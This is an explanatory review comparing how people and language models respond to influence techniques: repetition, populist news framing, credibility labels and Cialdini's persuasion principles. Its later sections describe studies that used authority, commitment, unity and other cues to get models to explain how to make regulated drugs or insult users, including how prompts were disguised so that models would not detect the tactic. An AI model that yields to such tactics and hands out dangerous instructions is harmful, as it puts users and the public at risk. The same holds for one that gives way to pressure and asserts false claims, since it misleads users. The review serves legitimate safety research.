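# How People and Language Models Respond to the Same Influence Techniques

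## What a side-by-side comparison measures

An influence technique changes what someone says, believes or chooses without relying on a better argument. People find a claim truer after hearing it several times. They agree more readily to a large request after granting a small one, they follow experts and majorities, and their answers to a question change with its wording. They also respond to nudges, which steer choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing its cost much. The usual example is a box already ticked on a form. Psychologists and behavioural economists have measured such effects for decades. In the 2020s, researchers began testing the same techniques on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

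A matched comparison sets people's and models' responses to the same influence technique side by side. Some of the models' responses look strikingly human. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) calls models "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social influence as people do without having human experience. When the same technique moves both a person and a model, what the result shows depends largely on what the experimenter counted as a participant and which people the model was compared with.

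### From people to models

In an influence experiment, the researcher randomly assigns participants to two groups. The treatment group does a task with the technique, and the control group does the same task without it. The outcome is what the researcher records at the end, such as a rating or a choice, and susceptibility is how much the technique changes that outcome compared with the control condition. Random assignment makes the groups similar in all other respects (age, mood, politics), apart from chance differences, so the technique explains any remaining difference in the outcome. A moderator is a condition that makes the effect stronger or weaker.

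*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) makes a simple side-by-side comparison. In the human data, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 saw no credibility label, and 244 saw a label, attributed to an AI system, that ranged from inaccurate to accurate. The label is the influence, and the participant's political affiliation is a possible moderator. Hoq and Weninger turned each human observation into a prompt containing a short description of the participant, the headline and, in the treatment condition, the label. They gave these prompts to three models and asked for one whole-number rating per prompt.

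*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the standard method as a prompt with three parts: a person to simulate, a stimulus, and a questionnaire. The description of the person affects what the comparison measures. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as asking a model to predict how a given type of person would respond. A model could do this well because its training text contains a great deal about people. It could correctly predict that a conservative voter will trust a label, for example, without being swayed by the label itself. Experiments that put a request directly to the model, with no one to impersonate, come closer to testing the model's own susceptibility.

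A language model produces each word based on the text in its context window, which includes its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. A new run normally starts without the previous conversation. Unlike in a study of people, an experimenter can therefore put the same model through both the control and the treatment thousands of times, with no memory carried over between runs.

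Two features of the model itself, its post-training and its reasoning setting, can also change the result. Post-training follows the first pass of training on large amounts of text. It turns a model into an assistant and includes teaching it to refuse some requests. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that one common form of post-training rewards the answers human annotators prefer, which can make a model inclined to agree with whatever it is given. The reasoning setting determines how much intermediate reasoning, if any, a model writes out before it answers. Meincke and colleagues switched reasoning on for all three of their models. An effect measured in one version of a model under one reasoning setting may not hold for another version or setting.

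### One run is not one person

A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Close to zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values its answers vary more. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) notes that the output can vary even at exactly zero, because of rounding in the computation and because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

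Researchers use this randomness to simulate a sample, treating each run as one participant. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 published experiments on three models this way, generating as many responses per condition as the original had participants. They acknowledge that people in a sample differ in personality and experience, whereas repeated runs mostly vary around a central tendency that training has fixed. Hoq and Weninger instead set the temperature to zero, so that the variation in their data came from the descriptions and the headlines.

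Suppose a researcher runs one model a thousand times in each of two conditions, and the answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.4. A shift of about 0.035 of a point would then pass the conventional test of significance. The shift would probably be real for that model and that exact wording, but Lin warns that treating the two thousand runs as if they were independent participants produces confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

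The shift may also not survive a rewording. Lin describes a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a variant of a false-belief test fell from 97.5% to zero when the experimenters placed an object on a box instead of in it. A treatment prompt nearly always differs from its control in more than the intended technique because it has extra words, and a model may react to those. Researchers can guard against this by writing control prompts that match the treatment in length and tone, as Meincke and colleagues did, and preferably by writing several versions of each prompt.

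### Which people the model is compared with

The human comparator, meaning the human data a study compares with the model's, comes in three forms. The best is a group of people tested in the same study. Hoq and Weninger, for example, used the same headlines and identical statistical models for people and language models. Such data let researchers compare the size of an effect as well as its direction, and check whether the same moderators influence it in both groups. The conclusions still apply only to the population sampled, which in their study was regular news readers fluent in English, recruited online.

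Many studies instead take their human figures from an earlier experiment. This is cheap and allows great breadth, but the materials tend to drift. Cui and colleagues had to adapt the prompts for 35.3% of their studies before the models reliably registered the manipulation. A model may also have met the original materials in training. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 human–model studies in which only one compared predictions on new scenarios with human predictions of the same data. (Cui's team did look for signs of exposure: GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of main effects from studies before 2022 and 68.2% from later ones, a difference that chance could explain.)

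The older human result may itself be wrong. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used 14 published findings that a large replication project had retested on people, and five had failed to replicate. A model that shows no effect where the original paper reported one may therefore agree with people. Researchers can compare a model's effect with an earlier experiment's in direction and rough size, but the comparison is no more reliable than that experiment.

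In the weakest kind of comparison, researchers test only models and rely on established psychological findings about people, as Meincke and colleagues do. A careful study of this type can show that a technique works on models and pushes them in the same direction as people, but not whether models are more or less susceptible, because no people received the same request under the same conditions.

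### Five ways the results can relate

Whatever the comparator, a model's effect can stand in five relations to the human one. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Outcome | Model's effect relative to the human effect | Example, if people move by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Same direction, clearly larger | 25 points |
| Similar | Same direction, about the same size | 9 points |
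| Weakened | Same direction, clearly smaller | 4 points |
| Absent | No detectable change from control | About 0 points |
| Reversed | Opposite direction | −6 points |

A single experiment can produce several of these at once. Hoq and Weninger measured the effect of the credibility label by partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that the label accounts for after setting aside variation due to the other factors. The effect was tiny for people, at about .003. It was similar for GPT-5.2 (.002) and weakened for the mid-sized model Gemma 2 (.001). For Llama 3.2, the smallest of the three, it was .168, more than fifty times the human value. These differences make it hard to generalize about language models' susceptibility. Calling Gemma's effect "weakened" also leaves out that it depended more on political affiliation than the human effect did (.008 against .002).

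"Absent" means that the experimenter found no effect, and a study with few runs will miss small ones. It is still a common result in older work. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024), a review of models up to GPT-4, reports that GPT-3 showed only three of six human decision biases. Where the original human studies had found no effect, the models that Cui and colleagues tested still produced significant main effects in 68% to 83% of cases, which one can count as amplification from roughly zero.

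A technical choice can reverse the direction of an effect. Saynova and colleagues found three cases in which changing only the model's temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

### What the numbers mean

An effect size measures how strong an effect is, and the choice of measure can determine which label a result gets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. Suppose a technique raises agreement from 45% to 55% among people and from 10% to 20% in a model. Agreement rises by ten points in both cases, so the effects look similar on this measure.

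Measured by the odds ratio, the effect is larger on the model than on people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is the odds after the change divided by the odds before it. The people's odds go from 45/55 (0.82) to 55/45 (1.22), which gives an odds ratio of 1.49. The model's odds go from 10/90 (0.11) to 20/80 (0.25), which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Both the percentage-point change and the odds ratio are correct, but they measure different things. The percentage-point change measures how many extra answers changed, while the odds ratio takes account of how rare the answer was to begin with. Since models and people often start from different baselines, a comparison should give the baselines as well.

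For ratings, the usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_p}$$

Here $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation, essentially an average of the spread within the two groups. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) repeats the convention that an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

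If a technique moves the average answer by one point on a seven-point scale for both people and a model, the effect sizes can still differ. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d = 1/1.5 = 0.67. With bell-shaped answers, the average treated person would score higher than about three quarters of the control group. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs, then d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the average treated run would score higher than 99% of the control runs. The values of d differ only because the standard deviations do. The standard deviation for people measures how much they differ from one another, while the model's measures how much its output varies from run to run.

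Spreads of that size are realistic. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) lists standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.40 for six models on a five-point personality score. At low temperatures, effect sizes can become absurdly large. Saynova and colleagues obtained twelve effects above 4.0 and one of 21.6, while no effect in the human replication project, including the original studies, exceeded 2.0. If every run returns the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. Low variance can also accompany a small d when answers cluster at one end of the scale and the treatment has no room to move them further.

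A larger d can come from a larger difference between group means as well as from a smaller standard deviation, and Cui and colleagues measured the two separately. In GPT-4's data, the standard deviations were 44.8% lower than in the human studies, which alone would multiply d by about 1.8. The differences between group means were 147.3% larger, which alone would multiply it by about 2.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 showed the same pattern. These models date from 2024 or earlier and the figures are averages over many different experiments, but on this evidence the models' responses did shift more than people's. The safest practice is to report the raw shift next to d, or to divide both the human and the model shift by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.67 for each in the example above.

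### Degree and kind

Even if the measurements are sound and the effects are similar, there are two ways to read the result. People and models may differ only in degree, showing the same sort of response at different strengths, or they may differ in kind, with responses that have a different structure or cause.

Doors, for example, can differ in degree or in kind. A stiff door and a well-oiled one differ in degree, because each opens faster the harder someone pushes. A supermarket's sliding door differs from both in kind, because a sensor opens it and pushing harder has no effect. It may open just as quickly as the others, so timing the doors would not reveal this difference, but varying the push or examining the mechanism would.

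Influence experiments vary the influence attempt by changing moderators, the factors that alter a technique's effect. Models have so far reproduced these interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, less well than main effects. Cui and colleagues recovered 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate in people, so the gap is weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than it looks. Lin argues that the prompt "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" makes words of agreement more probable in a model, without the concern for status or belonging that drives conformity in people. Whether this is a different kind of response, or the same kind described in terms of its underlying mechanism, is still in dispute.

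## Repeated statements and populist news framing

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earliest matched comparisons. It is now mainly of historical interest because its model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, is long out of use. Earlier work had recorded which views and personality traits a model expresses. This study examined whether text earlier in the prompt could change a model's answers in the way that influence changes people's. If so, researchers could use models much as biologists use mice in drug research, as imperfect but cheap stand-ins for people. The study tested two techniques, repetition and populist framing of the news.

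### Repetition in people and in GPT-3

People tend to find repeated statements truer, even without any evidence for them. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and first demonstrated it in 1977. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect size of d = 0.50. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and take that ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. The effect is stronger with more repetitions and weaker with a longer interval.

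A typical experiment has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants see a list of statements and complete a task, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of each statement in a second list, which includes some statements from the first. Researchers then compare each statement's truth ratings between participants who had already seen it and those who had not.

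Griffin and colleagues wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland". They recruited 1,000 UK residents online, each of whom rated 32 statements in each phase, with 16 statements appearing in both. The 1,000 simulated participants received the same sequences. GPT-3 kept no memory from one prompt to the next, so the researchers began the test prompt with the earlier statements and GPT-3's ratings of them. The model therefore had every earlier statement word for word in its context window, while people had to rely on what they remembered from a few minutes before.

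Participants rated statements on six-point scales for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). The last three ratings help show whether repetition affects truth in particular. If repeated statements were also rated more important and more cheerful, the cause could be a general preference for familiar things, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The researchers also included cases where participants rated the same attribute in both phases, because earlier work had found that repetition does not make a statement seem truer to people who judged its truth when they first saw it.

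To describe the results, Griffin and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a statement's average rating after exposure, $r'$, from its average rating without exposure, $r$:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the boost for a statement that starts at 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt is the change in the boost for each point higher that a statement starts. When the earlier rating was for an attribute other than truth, the offset for truth was 0.26 for people (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.54 for GPT-3 (0.22 to 0.95). The tilts were −0.15 for people and −0.18 for GPT-3, so doubtful statements gained most. A statement that people rated 2 when it was new would rise by about 0.49, and one they rated 5 would rise by only 0.04. For GPT-3, the gains would be 0.81 and 0.27.

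GPT-3's estimated boost in truth ratings from repetition is about twice the human one, but the intervals overlap and the researchers did not test the difference, so the result falls between "similar" and "amplified". The boost disappeared in both groups when they had already rated truth in the exposure phase, and none of the other attributes had an offset clearly different from zero.

Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that people and GPT-3 show the same pattern is slightly too strong. GPT-3's tilts for sentiment and importance were both −0.19, with intervals that exclude zero, although the paper does not mark them as significant. Exposure therefore seems to have pulled GPT-3's more extreme ratings on these attributes towards the middle, and the human data show no clear sign of this. The boost also varied more from statement to statement in GPT-3 than in people, and some of GPT-3's baseline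 ratings were odd. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, or "definitely true", while people gave it 2.0.

### Repetition in newer models

Three years later, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four small models with the same 100 statements. The researchers told each model that it was a Twitter/X user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

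| Attribute | Gemma 3 (4B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

The four models each responded differently to repetition. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, especially importance, which looks like the mere exposure effect. It led Llama to rate statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. It had no effect on the truth ratings of GPT-5-nano, the only OpenAI model in the group, but slightly lowered its ratings of interest.

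Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows an illusory truth effect like GPT-3's, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. That conclusion depends on the analysis, since in their simpler regression a statement that started at the midpoint gained about as much on truth (0.87) as on importance (0.88). Average truth ratings probably rose more because they started lower, as 65 of the 100 statements are false and repetition raised low ratings more than high ones. People in the 2023 experiment showed no boost on importance or sentiment, so Gemma's pattern is less like the human one than the term "illusory truth effect" suggests.

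These results cast doubt on whether the 2023 finding applies to language models in general. They do not show whether newer models are more or less susceptible than people, because Bouleimen and colleagues tested no people, used a different scale and repeated each statement five times instead of once. Ratings also depended on the rest of the feed, with differences between feeds accounting for 25.3% of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements themselves (24.3%). The researchers chose small models for their speed and acknowledge that larger models, or models that reason before answering, may behave differently.

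GPT-5-nano's result also doesn't guarantee that a model will hold its position in a longer conversation. Bouleimen and colleagues contrast it with another team's finding of a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (2025), a survey of misinformation research, reports that persuasion by repetition increases the misinformation rate in most models. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sustained pressure led models to assert that the Earth is flat. But such conversations usually combine repetition with arguments and appeals, whereas the illusory truth effect concerns repetition alone.

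Repetition can also happen earlier, during training. *CogBias* suggests a parallel with the human effect, because models can express high confidence in false claims that appeared often in their training text. Griffin and colleagues considered exposing GPT-3 to their statements through further training, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than taking part in an illusory truth experiment.

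### Populist framing in 15 countries

Griffin and colleagues took their human figures on populist news framing from Bos and colleagues (2019), who ran an online experiment with 7,286 people in 15 countries in 2017. Every participant read a mock news item in which a fictional foundation warned that people's purchasing power would fall. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both for the harm to ordinary hardworking citizens. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the message (for example, that the economy would decline) and how willing they were to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition.

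Bos and colleagues expected blame to increase both agreement and willingness to act. They also predicted that populist framing would work better on people who scored high on relative deprivation, the feeling of getting less than one deserves compared with others. They measured this beforehand with statements such as "I never received what I in fact deserved".

Griffin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,153 simulated participants and ran the same regressions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

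| Effect, in points on a seven-point scale | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on agreement | +0.079* | +0.478* |
| Blaming immigrants, on agreement | −0.118* | −0.927* |
| Blaming both, beyond the separate effects, on agreement | −0.140 | +0.541* |
| Blaming politicians, on willingness to act | +0.037 | +0.463* |
| Blaming immigrants, on willingness to act | −0.243* | −1.090* |
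| Blaming both, beyond the separate effects, on willingness to act | +0.146 | +0.324* |
| Change in the politician effect per point of deprivation, on willingness to act | +0.062* | 0.000 |
| Change in the immigrant effect per point of deprivation, on willingness to act | +0.086* | −0.025 |

Blaming immigrants backfired with human readers, which surprised Bos and colleagues. They suggested that readers may have found the accusation far-fetched and silently argued against it, or that they censored their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. GPT-3 reproduced the backfire on both measures, as well as the gain in agreement from blaming politicians. Its training text may have included the paper, which had been public for years. But if GPT-3 had simply learned these results from the paper, it should arguably also have reproduced the role of relative deprivation, which Bos and colleagues report among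 their main findings.

Griffin and colleagues emphasise that no effect was significant in both groups but in opposite directions. The effect sizes match much less well. Blaming immigrants lowered GPT-3's agreement by 0.68 human standard deviations (SD = 1.37) and people's by 0.09, a nearly eightfold difference and a clear case of amplification. Three effects were significant for GPT-3 but not for people. GPT-3's simulated participants were also more willing overall to act, such as by signing petitions, averaging 5.74 against 3.81 for people.

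GPT-3 did not reproduce the way relative deprivation changes the effect of the framing, and other comparisons have found similar gaps. Among people, blaming immigrants lowered willingness to act by about half a point for those who felt least deprived and left it unchanged for those who felt most deprived. In GPT-3, willingness fell by roughly a point regardless of deprivation. Too little data is unlikely to explain this difference. There were fewer simulated participants than real ones, but their answers varied less than half as much, so the estimates should be about equally precise. GPT-3 did not ignore the deprivation scores either, since simulated participants with higher scores agreed more and were more willing to act, as people were.

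The fault may lie partly in how the researchers built the participants. They drew each trait at random from published summary statistics, with no correlation between deprivation and, say, political ideology. If deprivation affects real people's responses through a correlated trait of this sort, the simulated participants could not have shown the moderation, however good the model was. (For agreement, relative deprivation did not moderate the framing in either group.)

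### Being influenced and simulating someone who is

The prompt in the framing experiment looked like a person's nearly finished survey form, and it did not ask GPT-3 for its own opinion. It gave the person's country, age, gender, education and politics, then their answers to the deprivation questions, and then the news article. The last answer was blank, and GPT-3 filled it in with a number.

The article could have changed that number in two ways. It could have made the model more or less inclined to endorse the claim that the economy will decline, regardless of whose answer it was supposed to give. Or it could have led the model to predict that this particular person would agree less after reading an article blaming immigrants.

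Griffin and colleagues wanted a stand-in for human participants, which only has to give the answers that people would give, so it hardly matters for their purpose whether the model is itself swayed or is portraying people who are. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will endorse a false claim because a document repeats it five times does need to tell these apart. The repetition experiment comes closer to testing this, because its simulated participants had no age, nationality or politics, and the recap addressed the model as "you". Bouleimen and colleagues told the model that it was a Twitter/X user, which makes their test more of a simulation. GPT-5-nano showed no effect, which could mean that repetition does not sway the model, or that the model does not portray a user whom repetition sways.

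Griffin and colleagues discuss several compatible explanations for their results. In what they call a "parrot" explanation, the training text contains traces of people being influenced, and the model reproduces them. In a "mechanistic" explanation, a statement's earlier appearance might change the network's internal activity in a way that makes the word "true" more likely, perhaps through something like fluency. A model could have acquired such a mechanism because it learned to imitate people. A language model predicts text even when it answers as itself, so the fact that it is predicting does not rule out influence.

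A better test is whether the change extends beyond role-play. Researchers could run the same treatment with and without asking the model to play a person, a comparison neither team made, and separately ask it to forecast how people would respond. They could also check whether a repeated claim appears in the model's later work, such as summaries or fact-checks. A shift that appears only when the model plays a person is best described as simulation. If it also appears in the model's ordinary answers, the technique has influenced the model in the way that matters to its users.

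If GPT-3 was predicting people's responses in the framing experiment, it did not capture how they differed between countries. In the human data, average agreement differed by more than two points between Sweden and Greece. The differences between countries in GPT-3's answers were about a tenth as large and were unrelated to those in the human data. Part of the reason may be that Bos and colleagues' participants read the article in their own languages, while every simulated participant read it in English.

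## Cialdini's persuasion principles and the parahuman claim

Griffin and colleagues asked whether influence changes how a model rates a statement. A harder test is whether influence can get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, of the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, ran this test with several colleagues in 2025 and again, on newer models, in 2026. They describe models as "parahuman" in this work.

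### Seven ways to get a yes

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of both studies, groups persuasion techniques under seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to credible experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have taken a position, or done something small, try to act consistently with it.
- Liking: people cooperate more with those they like, such as someone who has just praised them.
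- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: things seem more valuable when they are rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people judge what is appropriate by what others like them do.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as family or compatriots.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested all seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. They made two requests that the model often refused, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle, they wrote a treatment prompt and a control prompt that removed or weakened the principle. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and condition, 28,000 in all, and used GPT-4o mini to score each reply as compliance or refusal. The model complied in 33.3%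 of control conversations and 72.0% of treatment conversations.

Individual results varied widely. All 2,000 commitment conversations ended in compliance, compared with about 10% of their controls. Praise made no difference to the drug request, because the model already answered the control version 99.9% of the time. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase in compliance fell from 39 percentage points to 28.

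A pilot also tested GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini, on 49 pairings of a principle with a request. GPT-4o complied fully without any persuasion in 12 pairings and never complied, with or without persuasion, in 10. In the other 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33% with persuasion. The average rise over all 49 pairings cannot have been more than about 6 points, so the large effect found in GPT-4o mini did not carry over to GPT-4o.

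### The 2026 study

The second study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, tested three reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Meincke and colleagues dropped the insults and asked only how to make regulated substances. They grouped the substances on the official US lists by pharmacological type and measured how often the models answered when no persuasion was used. They then picked one substance from each of six groups, choosing only from those that the models sometimes, but not always, explained how to make. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and condition, for a total of 126,000.

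Choosing substances this way avoids the floor and ceiling effects that spoiled the GPT-4o pilot, but it also selects requests that the models already sometimes granted. The resulting average is a fair estimate of persuasion's effect on such requests. The effect would probably be smaller on requests that models almost never grant.

Newer models often hedge, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no score with three levels. A reply counted as no compliance if the model refused, partial compliance if it named ingredients but held back details such as quantities or temperatures, and full compliance if it gave a substantive procedure with such details. A language model scored the replies. To check its scores, human raters scored a random sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, a news report with interviews. The rank correlation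 between the human and automated scores was about .73, where 1 would mean that both put the replies in the same order.

That is reasonable agreement, but a rank correlation stays just as high if the automated judge is consistently more lenient than people. It is therefore better evidence for the comparisons between conditions than for the absolute rates. Dolan also describes the control rate as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests partial answers count towards it. If so, the headline figures overstate how often a model gave full instructions.

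Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the rates without and with each principle. The 2025 column averages the two requests, and the odds ratios come from the rounded 2026 percentages.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini (2025) | Three reasoning models (2026) | Odds ratio (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 18% → 84% | 25% → 35% | 1.6 |
| Commitment | 10% → 100% | 47% → 83% | 5.5 |
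| Liking | 64% → 75% | 19% → 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 49% → 57% | 24% → 31% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | 31% → 81% | 54% → 63% | 1.5 |
| Social proof | 46% → 57% | 57% → 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | 16% → 50% | 23% → 45% | 2.7 |
| All | 33% → 72% | 35% → 51% | 1.9 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. With 3,000 conversations per condition in each combination, a rise of about two and a half points is enough for significance, so the size of the rises tells more than the count. Commitment alone supplies about a third of the total, and without it the average rise is 12 points. (Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. That was true in 2025, but in 2026 the odds slightly less than doubled.)

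Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because each effect depends heavily on how they worded the principle. Their two studies support this warning, since authority added 66 points in 2025 and 10 in 2026, while social proof added 11 and then 19.

They attribute the smaller average effect in 2026 to differences from the 2025 study, whose model was smaller, did not use reasoning, and faced an easier request, the insult. The last reason does not fit their data. In 2025, persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug, and GPT-4o mini was more willing to answer the drug request than the insult request. The 2025 drug may have been an easier case than the six substances tested in 2026, but the insult request did not inflate the 2025 result.

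### What "parahuman" claims

In their 2025 paper, Meincke and colleagues use "parahuman" to mean acting "in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behavior". A parahuman model responds as if it enjoyed flattery or felt indebted for a favour, whether or not it has such feelings, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

One proposed explanation is that models learn this behaviour from their training text, where mentions of experts, favours and family are often followed by agreement. Titles and credentials, for example, tend to come before words of acceptance. A model that learns to predict the next word therefore learns that agreement is more likely after such cues. Post-training may then strengthen the tendency, because human annotators reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative, and in doing so may also reward giving way to social pressure.

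Meincke and colleagues call this the most plausible account but say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. Researchers could test the account by running the same prompts on one model before and after post-training. The effects should already be present in the earlier version if the training text alone is responsible, and should grow after post-training if human feedback adds to them. Both Wharton studies used only finished assistants, so they cannot separate the two sources.

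Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan about one observation that fits the parahuman account. They report that a model is more likely to do something if the user mentions a survey of people who said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people and few of people following a survey of AIs. Meincke and Shapiro's 2025 data fit the account less well. The social-proof prompt for the insult described how other language models had behaved, and compliance rose from 90.4% to 95.8% when the prompt said that most of them, rather than few, had complied.

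*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) isolates this factor better by keeping the advice the same and changing only whether it comes from human experts or from other language models. The models gave more weight to the human experts. This may be deference to people, but the paper also raises the possibility that models estimate how reliable a source is. Trusting experts because they are usually right is sensible and doesn't require a tendency to obey.

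The word "parahuman" also implies a comparison with people, but neither study tested any, so the likeness rests on older experiments in which people faced different requests. For authority, the 2025 paper cites a 1966 study in which nurses more often followed improper medical orders when the caller claimed to be a physician. The researchers emphasise the resemblance to people, although the paper also states that its effects were about ten times as large as is typical in social science, which would ordinarily count as amplification.

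### What else the prompts changed

The control prompts indicate how much incidental wording matters, because they all made the same requests without the full persuasive cue. In 2025, GPT-4o mini explained the drug in 0.7% of conversations when the user simply asked. It did so in 99.9% in the control for liking, where the user first remarked on how impressive humans are and then asked for help with a chemistry question. These two controls differ by as much as the effect of the strongest principle.

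The newer models were steadier, but their control rates in 2026 still ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, even though the models and the six substances were the same. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the increase from commitment and four times the increase from scarcity. Researchers therefore cannot learn much about a principle in general from one pair of wordings, however many times they repeat the conversation.

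Some of the 2026 contrasts use closely matched prompts. In the authority example, both prompts describe a scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and only the person who asks the question differs. The liking example compares praise for the model's past explanations with a neutral mention of them. Authority produced a rise of 10 points and liking a rise of 7.

Other examples change more than one thing. The social-proof example adds that students commonly look for different ways to make the substance. This describes what others do, but it also makes the request look like ordinary coursework, which a model weighing the risk of answering has reason to treat as safer. In the unity example, a sister asks the question instead of a stranger. She shares an identity with the person she asks, as the principle requires, but that person also knows her intentions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that,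 for one substance, this substitution raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

The scarcity example formats the request as a message between computer programs and adds technical details indicating that the system will soon restart. The control leaves those details out, so the effect could come from time pressure or from the details making the message look more like an automatic request. A better control would keep the details but give a distant restart time.

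The reciprocity result, by contrast, may be an underestimate. Both versions offer the model a favour, instructions for a related compound, and differ only in whether the user copied them out by hand or photographed them. The 7-point difference is therefore between a large favour and a small one, rather than between a favour and none.

Four of the seven published examples (authority, liking, social proof and unity) also assign the model the role of a chemistry student. The model might then be portraying how a student would answer a sister or a famous scientist, the same simulation problem found in Griffin and colleagues' framing experiment. This matters for the claim about the model's psychology, but hardly at all for concerns about dangerous instructions, because the instructions are the same whatever role the model plays. A more direct test of authority would drop the role and have the user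 introduce herself as an expert.

Appeals to authority had a much smaller effect in an experiment on medical misinformation. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes the experiment, in which Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted false medical claims in 31.7% of neutral prompts and 34.6% of prompts that appealed to authority, an odds ratio of about 1.1. They accepted false advice far more often when it appeared in a clinical record than when the same kind of misinformation appeared in a social media context. A document that looks official may therefore influence a model more than an explicit appeal to an expert, although accepting a claim is a different outcome from granting a forbidden request.

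### When the model notices

The three newer models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and sometimes they commented on the tactic. In the liking condition, one wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when a model detects a tactic, it does the opposite of what the user wants and compliance falls sharply. They compared this to the way people resist persuasion once they recognise it.

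To get around this, the researchers made their prompts subtler. In the scarcity prompt, for example, they put the restart time in a long list of dull technical details so that the models would not suspect artificial time pressure. The 21 positive results come from wordings that the researchers adapted after seeing blunter ones fail, so they show that some version of each principle works, but not that a typical version does. An outside researcher describes the study as preregistered, meaning that the team committed to a plan in advance. Preregistration prevents researchers from dropping unwelcome results afterwards, but it does not correct for selecting prompts beforehand.

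Models could also resist because developers train them to look for signs of bad intent. Conspicuous flattery before a question about a controlled substance is such a sign, and it could make the request look more dangerous even to a model with no humanlike dislike of manipulation. Adding the same obvious flattery to a harmless request, such as one for a long and tedious summary, would help distinguish these explanations. People often resent being manipulated even into harmless chores, but if a model is only assessing danger, the flattery should not make it less likely to comply.

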